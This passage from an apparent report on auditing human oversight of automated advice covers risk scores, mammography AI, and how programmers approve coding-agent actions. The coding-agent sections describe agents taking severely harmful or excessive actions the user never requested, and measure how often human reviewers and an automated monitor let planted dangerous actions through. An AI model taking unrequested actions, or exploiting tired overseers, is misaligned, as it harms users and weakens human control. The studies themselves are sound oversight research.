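Below 50%, the AI does more harm than good even though nobody sees its advice. It confirms clinicians' wrong answers and sends their right ones to a colleague, who sometimes overturns them. But the department would notice the problem, because the number of cases needing a second reading would suddenly triple.

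### What gaze and reading time reveal

None of these experiments recorded how carefully people examined the case. Eye trackers give a closer measure by recording fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 experienced readers in the British breast screening programme for *Automation bias in action*. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system, which marked suspicious areas and scored them out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something harmless in 14 cancer-free women.

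For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But in the cases where the AI raised a false alarm, their median specificity (the share of cancer-free women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. The AI's low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas but scored none above 35. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked it as suspicious without AI, and only two did so with it. Because the order of the rounds was fixed, the readers could also have become less willing to call anything suspicious by the second round, which would also lead them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women.

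The changes in gaze were much smaller. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Taib attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search effort, but such a small average difference can hardly explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity by itself. It could still matter if the missing fixation would have landed on the cancer, but an average cannot show whether it would have.

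Radiologists can search less of an image and still read it more accurately. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, their fixations covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%), but they looked at lesions for longer (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4). Their overall accuracy improved, with the AUC rising from 0.93 to 0.97. An auditor who treated lower coverage as carelessness would have misjudged them, though searching less could be dangerous when the AI marks nothing.

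In a pilot study of chest X-rays, coverage changed in the opposite direction. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists 180 images with and without boxes around suspected lesions. When the boxes were correct, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer on average and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

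One of the three radiologists was much faster than the others, with a median of 5.2 seconds on these images, compared with 13.2 and 14.6. This radiologist's answers also matched the boxes most often. On 12 healthy images with a false box, the fast reader was right on 2 when the box was shown and 7 when it was not. The others were right on 10 and 11 with the box shown. This fits the idea that very short reading times can identify people who accept advice unchecked, but one person is not enough to set a threshold. The fast reader was also fast without the boxes, so speed alone does not show reliance on the AI.

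Longer reading times are just as ambiguous. In Taib's study, median time rose from 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing to 34 seconds when it marked four or more areas, according to AuntMinnie. Doctors may have spent the extra time on careful evaluation or simply on dismissing more marks.

Even a long look at the right spot doesn't mean that the reader evaluated it correctly. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes early work in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists who were searching chest X-rays for nodules, and divided the nodules they missed into three groups:

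| Type of error | What the eye tracker recorded | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The radiologist never looked at the nodule | about 30% |
| Recognition | Looked for less than 0.6 seconds | about 25% |
| Decision | Looked for longer, but did not report it | about 45% |

The radiologist had looked at the nodule in about 70% of the errors. The time limit is only a rough guide to what happened after that look. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of search errors, points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single limit may misclassify some errors.

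Gaze is still informative when auditors know where the important evidence is. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, participants read medical cases with a correct or incorrect suggested diagnosis. Those who reached the right diagnosis despite an incorrect suggestion had spent longer on the information that supported the right diagnosis. This may have helped them reject the suggestion, or they may have looked longer because they already doubted it.

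The type of error matters more to a designer than total viewing time. If readers never look at the cancers the AI misses, the software could hide its marks until they have searched the whole image. If they look and then dismiss what they see, a longer search will not help, and they may need training on the kinds of cancer the AI tends to miss.

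## Officials who may override a risk score

Public agencies that score people for risk usually record the score and the official's decision. An auditor can count the overrides, but agencies rarely record the official's initial judgement, and the right answer may never become known. A study of a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania avoided part of this problem because a technical fault had given the staff some wrong scores.

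### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to "screen in", or send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which used public records such as earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history. For each child, it estimated the probability of a later removal from home and of another call to the hotline. The tool converted these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest one. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, it also displayed the label "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

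De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied 11,802 calls in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using data from January 2015 to December 2017. They excluded calls on which staff had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse, which the county must always investigate.

Staff used the tool when choosing which calls to investigate. The overall share they investigated stayed at about 45% after its introduction, probably because the agency had no capacity for more, but among calls whose correct score was above the mandatory threshold, the share rose from 58% to 71%.

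The fault occurred because database queries wrongly returned zero for some facts about a family. The researchers later recalculated the scores and found that most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were on the wrong side of the mandatory threshold.

| Calls after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score was mandatory, whatever the screen displayed | 71% |
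| Screen displayed "mandatory" | 66% |
| Screen displayed "mandatory", but the correct score was not | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, all other calls | about 30% |

Staff therefore overrode 43% of the wrong "mandatory" labels. They probably overrode about 29% of the correct ones, because the 71% in the first row hardly varied with the displayed score. The difference is real, but staff still investigated more than half of the families the tool wrongly labelled. An unnecessary investigation can harm a family.

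The officials were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated high-risk calls as often as when the label appeared. When a score was too high, they investigated less often only if it fell in the top band. In the lower bands, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones. This comparison did not separate small errors from large ones, so some of those errors may have been too small to matter.

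### Why the fault was a better test than ordinary overrides

An ordinary override is only evidence of a disagreement. An auditor cannot tell from the log whether a call worker who dismissed a score of 19 had heard something reassuring that is not in the database or was underestimating the danger.

The fault changed the displayed score but not the family, the call or the records staff could open themselves. If staff had followed the score blindly, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not that score was correct. The fault worked like an accidental planted-error test, in which auditors insert a known error into a system's output and record whether people catch it. As De-Arteaga and colleagues note, nobody could ethically run such a trial on real reports of child abuse.

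The test had flaws. The errors were not random, because a query that wrongly returns zero can only affect a family that has something on record. Families whose scores were too low may have had long histories, which staff could see in the database. Some scores also differed because information about the adults had changed since the call, so the recalculation partly used hindsight. Even a correctly calculated score is a prediction and may be wrong about a particular child.

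The results also do not show that staff noticed the fault. They may have judged each call on its merits. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not detect it. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment similarly rejected many wrong recommendations without recognising that the AI was failing.

The researchers think it helped that staff could still consult the original records and had learned to do the job without a score. They leave open whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. An auditor could check by comparing the two groups.

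### When the result is known for only one choice

De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared the decisions with what social workers found when they visited. After the tool was introduced, 21% of investigations led to a new case (up from 18%), and 23% connected the family to a case already open (up from 19%). Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers accepted more than half of the families for services if the score had been too low, but only 15% of the others. Staff therefore seem to have had good reasons for investigating the calls whose scores were too low.

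The visits can't show whether staff were right to turn down the other calls, because no social worker visited those families. This is the selective labels problem, in which the result, or "label", is available only when the official chose a particular option, in this case to investigate. Suppose staff investigate 66 of 100 calls marked "mandatory" and find 40 families in need of help. The 34 overrides may have missed anywhere from none to 34 such families. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

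A later call about the same child provides some information, but a child may be in danger without anyone calling again. Comparing officials can help more if the agency assigns calls to them at random. Suppose one worker investigates 90 of 100 high-scoring calls and finds 45 families in need, while another investigates 60 of 100 and finds 40. Both received similar families, so the second worker's 30 extra overrides missed only about 5 families in need. Where assignment is not random, the agency could have a second person review a random sample of the calls that staff turned down.

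### How often Spanish police kept the automated score

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. The Interior Ministry launched it in 2007. When a woman reports violence, an officer completes a questionnaire, and the software adds up the weighted answers to give a risk level. Under the version introduced in 2019, the officer marked 35 indicators as present or absent, and the levels were "not appreciated", low, medium, high and extreme. The level determines what protection she receives and how soon the police reassess her case.

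Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers kept the automated level in 95% of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, took this figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona, who is listed as a collaborator on a book by the system's developers, González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*. The figure therefore predates the 2019 questionnaire and comes from someone close to the system. The audit also describes it once as the share of officers who left the score unchanged, which is a different claim. If officers change 5% of scores, each of them may change one in 20, or a few may change many while the rest change none.

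The ministry refused Eticas access to its data, so the audit relied on public homicide records and interviews. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the ministry dismissed the audit because it used only 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments. That is a fair objection to generalising from the interviews, but it does not affect the 95% figure, which came from the thesis.

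The 95% figure predates several changes to the system, so it is not a reliable guide to the current rate. VioGén-2 replaced the original platform in October 2024 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025), and a new police protocol followed in mid-2025. The new model drops the "not appreciated" level (El Periódico de Ceuta, *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*). Police had made more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025 (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, *Instrucción 1/2025*, 2025), and the system held 106,992 active cases in November 2026 (Elia, *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, 2026). The ministry is now preparing another protocol with new risk factors (Borraz, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 2026).

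Outsiders have had little data to update it with. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times report, found that the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit. In November 2026, Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to disclose technical incidents in both versions (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*). A list of incidents could help auditors find a fault like the one in Allegheny County. They would also need the displayed scores, the corrected scores and the final decisions to learn how officers responded to it.

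### What a low override rate can mean

People who know VioGén explain the 95% in different ways. Professor López-Ossorio, one of the developers, told ABC News that officers who have used the tool a lot tend to trust its results. Their trust would be reassuring if they had learned from experience that the tool is usually right. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that some officers follow the tool blindly. Time pressure may also matter. Eticas cites evidence that officers relied more on the automated score when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload.

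Officials may also agree with a risk score because disagreeing takes more effort. In Allegheny County, call workers had to persuade a supervisor before they could override a "mandatory" label, but they needed no approval to follow one. Staff still overrode a third of these labels, and might have overridden more without the extra step.

The rules also determine which disagreements are recorded. According to Eticas, Spanish officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thought it too high could not record this as an override. An officer who thought it too low could either raise it directly or mark one more indicator as present and let the software raise it, in which case the log would show agreement. A 95% agreement rate can therefore include disagreements in both directions.

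Even an accurate override rate says little until auditors split it by whether the score was right. Suppose that two police stations each handle 1,000 cases and override 50 scores:

| | Station 1 | Station 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong scores | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong scores overridden | 45 (90%) | 10 (5%) |
| Right scores overridden | 5 of 950 (0.5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

Officers at the first station correct nearly every error, while those at the second override right and wrong scores equally often, which is no better than choosing at random. An override rate alone doesn't show this difference, so it is hard to use it to verify that officials are meeting a legal duty of human oversight. Approval rates for software agents have the same limitation.

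A higher override rate isn't necessarily safer. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which VioGén rated a woman's risk as low and officers reduced it to "not appreciated" without further enquiries. Her husband later killed her. In 2020 a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry liable for protecting her poorly. A rule that officers may only raise the level would have prevented this override, but it would also stop them from correcting scores that are too high, and those scores can divert limited police protection from women in greater danger.

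Auditors need to know which scores were wrong to make the split in the table, but they can't tell from VioGén's results. If the police protect a woman with a high score and no attack follows, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked. Auditors would usually use a control group to find out, but Eticas cites researchers who rule this out on legal, ethical and social grounds, since some women at risk would have to go without the system's protection. Auditors could instead give officers past case files with planted errors, which would put nobody at risk.

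### Differences between groups and between officials

An overall rate can also hide unequal treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap in jail rates between black and white defendants grew after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the scores more closely. Auditors would need to break down the overrides by the defendant's race and by judge or county to find these patterns.

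In Allegheny County, the researchers found no comparable problem. Among calls with a correct score above the mandatory threshold, the share that staff investigated rose for both black and white children after the county introduced the tool, slightly more for white children. That share did not vary with the poverty rate of the family's neighbourhood. But this analysis covered only high-risk calls, so it does not show whether staff corrected inflated scores equally often for black and white families. The study also did not compare individual call workers.

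In a summary reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Eticas warns that unless officers have clear instructions on when to intervene, women may receive different VioGén scores depending on which officer files the case.

These splits leave few cases in each category. For example, fifty overrides divided among ten officers, two groups of people, and right and wrong scores average about one per category. An auditor may have to combine several years of records, or look only for large differences between officers.

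### Identical advice under two labels

Officials may also respond to where they think a recommendation came from. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw one student exercise with an incorrect suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for teachers whose exercise had four of five answers correct, and 2 for the rest, whose exercise had only one correct. The researchers told a random subset of teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague and the rest that it came from an AI system. The teachers received a checklist showing which answers were correct, then gave their own mark.

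The main measure was the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would score 3.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Suggested mark too harsh | Suggested mark too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a colleague's | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Labelled as an AI's | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Adjusted difference (95% interval) | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

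Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the error left after correction was 22% larger with the AI label. The label made no clear difference to the lenient mark, but the interval for that result is wide enough to include an effect of the same size. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

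The explanation is less certain than the effect. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they saw the AI as competent and accountable. Yet on average the teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. They gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so the ratings may partly be justifications for that choice. The effect appeared larger among younger teachers and those more confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

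The checklist made the errors unusually easy to find, and each teacher marked only one exercise. In ordinary marking, a teacher would have to find the error first, often when tired or short of time, and might defer to the AI more or less than in the experiment.

Most of the error also remained when teachers believed that a colleague had suggested the harsh mark (1.38 points, compared with 1.58 for the AI). Without this comparison group, the researchers could have mistaken a general reluctance to change a suggested mark for deference to AI. Auditors who plant errors in police or child-protection files could make the same comparison by attributing half of the wrong scores to a colleague.

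## Programmers approving the actions of a coding agent

A call worker in Allegheny County decided once per call whether to follow the risk score. A programmer may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day from a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and takes actions such as running commands. Nobody can study each request as closely as a report of child abuse, so an auditor needs to know which requests programmers examine.

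### What a permission prompt leaves in the log

Anthropic has published a lot of data on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in manual mode the agent asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions so the user doesn't have to.

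Organisations can export a log of these decisions. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, each entry records the time, the tool the agent asked to use, whether the answer was accept or reject, and the source of that answer. An auditor needs the source to distinguish a person's click from a setting or a saved rule. If a programmer tells the agent not to ask again about some kind of action, the log of an interactive session attributes later approvals of that kind to the configuration. Counting them as human decisions would overstate how much people reviewed.

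By default, the entry omits the command. It also omits the reason for a refusal, so a programmer who saw a danger looks the same as one who wanted the job done differently. Definitions can also change between versions. Before version 2.1.216, the software logged some technical failures as refusals by the user, so an organisation's refusal rate could have fallen after the update even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

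In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 41 (20%) said they logged or audited the agents' actions.

### More automatic approval, and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported how supervision varies with experience, as part of an analysis of millions of interactions. It measured the share of sessions in which users let Claude Code run without approving anything manually, and the share of turns that users interrupted. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

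| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns interrupted | about 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two rows together as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The first row alone could suggest that people stop supervising the agent as they get used to it.

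Users don't always interrupt an agent to correct it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The interruption rate also depends on how long turns last. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. If experienced users set longer tasks, they have more time to interrupt each turn, so the rate could rise even if they paid no more attention per minute. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. It also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences. Users who reach 750 sessions may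 also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Above all, the data don't show what users missed. An interruption rate of 9% is reassuring only if users interrupted most of the turns in which the agent was about to do harm.

The same study also found that, among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company treats fewer interventions by its staff as good news, and more interruptions by its customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but the company gives a measure of results only for its staff.

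### What a 97% approval rate can show

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. It explained the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reporting that users had approved 97% of permission prompts. (The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93% in *the human in the loop illusion*.) Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine actions, but says a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex.

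The approval rate can't support that conclusion by itself. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and compare four reviewers:

| Reviewer | Prompts approved | Chance of stopping the dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the dangerous action | 999 (99.9%) | 100% |
| Approves everything | 1,000 (100%) | 0% |
| Refuses the dangerous action and 29 others they don't want | 970 (97%) | 100% |
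| Refuses 30 actions at random | 970 (97%) | 3% |

The approval rates of a perfect reviewer and one who never reads anything differ by a tenth of a percentage point. As with officials' override rates, two reviewers can have the same approval rate and offer completely different protection. The problem is worse here because dangerous actions are probably much rarer than wrong risk scores. If the assumption that one in 1,000 actions is dangerous is roughly right, nearly all the refusals in Anthropic's data had nothing to do with danger.

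Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting. The contrast with the 3% refusal rate for permission prompts shows that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. It is weaker evidence that they read plans more carefully than permission prompts. A user may reject a sound plan to improve it, and if plans need changes more often than single actions do, an equally careful reviewer would reject them more often.

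Comparisons over time will also become harder. When software handles the routine actions, the prompts that still reach a person are likely to be unusual, so the approval rate would probably fall even if people were no more careful than before.

### One dangerous prompt per tester

A planted-error test avoids the problem because the auditor knows which prompt is dangerous. A research vendor working for Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to describe a clearly dangerous action. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

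Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused (13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%). If one real prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, auditors would have to search about a million prompts to find about 1,000 dangerous ones, and judge each prompt themselves.

The testers refused about 17% of the planted actions early in a session, but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one planted prompt, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group, or whether the vendor chose the planted prompt's position at random. If the position was not random, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

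Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same actions and reports how often it disagreed with the testers. The full breakdown follows from those counts:

| | Auto mode blocked the action | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone stopped 89.0% of the dangerous actions. If a refusal by either the tester or auto mode had been enough to stop an action, the figure would have been 89.6%, so these testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. However, a more attentive reviewer might have caught some of the 110 dangerous actions that got past both.

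The test measures only how often people approve actions they should refuse. Someone who refused every request would have scored 100% and got no work done, so a full audit also needs the rate at which people refuse safe, useful actions. Because each person got only one planted prompt, the test gives a rate for the group but can't show which testers were careful.

Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The testers may also have been less careful than people who own the code, because they had no project of their own to lose. Their expertise is unclear, since the announcement calls them professional testers but its chart caption, as reproduced in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), calls them developers. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests don't make people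 safe. But he points out that auto mode missed 11% of the actions, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim to have stopped attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

However, developers don't always review an agent's actions more closely when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving them without close review more often than other developers did.

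Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. A severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comes closer to an outcome measure, but the difference can't be attributed to the type of review alone, because users chose the mode themselves, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

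### Careful with the code, less careful with the actions

A programmer can check an agent's work when it asks permission to act and when it hands over finished code. Some actions leave no trace in the code, so even a thorough code review won't reveal them. Wu and colleagues asked the same people about both checks.

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An auditor who saw that a team reviewed code thoroughly therefore could not assume that the team also examined permission prompts.

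Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. They don't claim that awareness makes people careless. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and click through more prompts, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. The answers are also self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

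Programmers may approve an agent's actions for reasons other than trust. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely practitioners examined requests depended on time pressure as well as on trust, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. The researchers warn tool designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may only have been tired. The same warning applies to auditors who use approvals to measure trust.

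Code review records can show how the same people change over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 code submissions by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. When all the reviews were pooled and ordered by experience, it rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments per review fell by 22%. Over roughly the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects went down, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

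Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, because people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. But comments don't measure inspection, since reviewers mostly comment when they find something to fix. Better code would therefore produce both more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers did not measure the code's quality and acknowledge that it may have improved. Submitting code with known faults early and late in each person's experience would distinguish habit from better code.

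### Whether agents wear out their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that weak oversight results from the design of agents. Users have to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, then asks for a decision that only an expert who has followed every step could make. People faced with many routine requests fall back on quick judgements, such as accepting a summary because it reads well.

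The paper also argues that, over a longer period, "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who leave the work to an agent get less practice and gradually lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. It takes this idea from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

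Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident, simplified summaries, which make the next user even less likely to look closely.

This is a position paper, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test supports the claim about attention within a session, but it isn't evidence of skills lost over months. For that claim, the paper relies mostly on research into other uses of AI and older kinds of automation. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and argues that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of a plan while an agent carries it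 out. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which gives the objection some support if those interruptions are a sign of monitoring.

The proposed remedies include several interaction measures. An organisation could check whether review time falls while approvals stay constant, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less as a session goes on, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. It could also plant known errors, and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. The planted errors are needed to interpret the other measures, because reviewers would also disagree less with an agent that had improved.

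Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the task. A programmer who knows the company records review times can leave each prompt open for ten seconds and then approve it without reading it.

### Fewer checks in better places

If frequent prompts exhaust people, one answer is to ask for approval less often, at well-chosen moments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks, and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Under its proposal, developers could relax the requirements for agents that had proved reliable. Anthropic likewise opposes rules that would require human approval of every action, arguing that they would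 slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when users should check an agent's work. Each check takes time, but if a check comes late, the agent may have to redo many steps because of an early mistake. The model picks the points that minimise the total expected time, including the time to find and correct mistakes and redo the affected steps. In an experiment with 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time with them.

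The experiment supports better placement of checks, but not fewer checks, because the alternative that the same participants tried had only one check. It measured speed and preference, and a schedule that saves time on ordinary mistakes may still be wrong for a rare action that nobody can undo.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a more direct test with a less encouraging result. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to allow or deny every action. In a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and left participants to decide on the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. A third group set its own rules in advance,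 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, such as spending money.

| | User decides on every action | AI model filters first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people in the first two groups faced the same seven excessive requests. Removing eight routine prompts did not make people better at refusing the excessive ones. The rules group did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so the comparison with that group was not fully randomized.

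Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. In Anthropic's test, the refusal rate was lowest after 50 or more. The excessive actions were also mild. For example, almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad it offered. Users can reasonably approve some actions they didn't request, so planted errors must be clearly wrong for a miss to count as a failure.

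Participants in Yan's study still refused mild excesses far more often than Anthropic's testers refused clear dangers. More than a third of the actions in the simulated day were excessive, which gave people a reason to stay alert. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Prompts for coding agents are often harder to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common kind of prompt shows only the command, on a single line, while prompts for file edits and plans give much more detail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, also criticises prompts that show a command but not its effect.

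The content of a prompt may therefore matter as much as its timing. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which display exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. But these developers may simply be more careful. To test whether the content itself makes a difference, an auditor could plant a dangerous action and randomly assign programmers to see a prompt with the command alone or one that also describes its effect.

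## Shared work recorded over many turns

A permission prompt concerns one action, and the log records whether the programmer accepted it. Writing, research and data analysis seldom involve such a clear decision to record. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, imagine two students who each work on an essay with an AI. The first types every word, but the AI comes up with the thesis and restructures key paragraphs. The second sets every goal and constraint and uses the AI as a typist. An instructor who sees only the two essays can't tell which student did more of the thinking.

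### Tracing who contributed each requirement

Kim and colleagues built CoTrace, which uses language models to estimate from a conversation log who shaped the work. It treats a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements, conditions that a reader can check with a yes or no. If the outcome is a day's itinerary for Manhattan, a requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. The analysis has four stages:

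1. A model splits each message into single actions, such as requesting or drafting, and gives each action a role. Proposing a goal or condition counts as shaping, and carrying one out counts as executing.
2. The model lists the requirements for each outcome and notes which actions created, revised or deleted them.
3. For each requirement, the software finds earlier turns with a similar meaning. The model then judges whether the actions in those turns influenced the requirement directly (4 or 5 points), indirectly (1 to 3 points) or not at all.
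4. The software adds up each party's points, separately for shaping and executing.

Suppose the AI drafts a packed itinerary and the user replies that they want a rest stop after lunch. The user earns 5 points for shaping because they stated the requirement. The AI might earn 3 points, or 38% of the total influence, because its draft prompted the requirement. But drafting counts as executing, so the AI's share of the shaping is zero.

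In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the models did 96–99% of the executing but only 11–26% of the shaping. Kim and colleagues also checked 30 of the requirements that users had created for indirect AI influence. In 60% of them, the user was reacting to something the AI had produced, such as a draft. The 11–26% figure probably leaves out much of this indirect influence.

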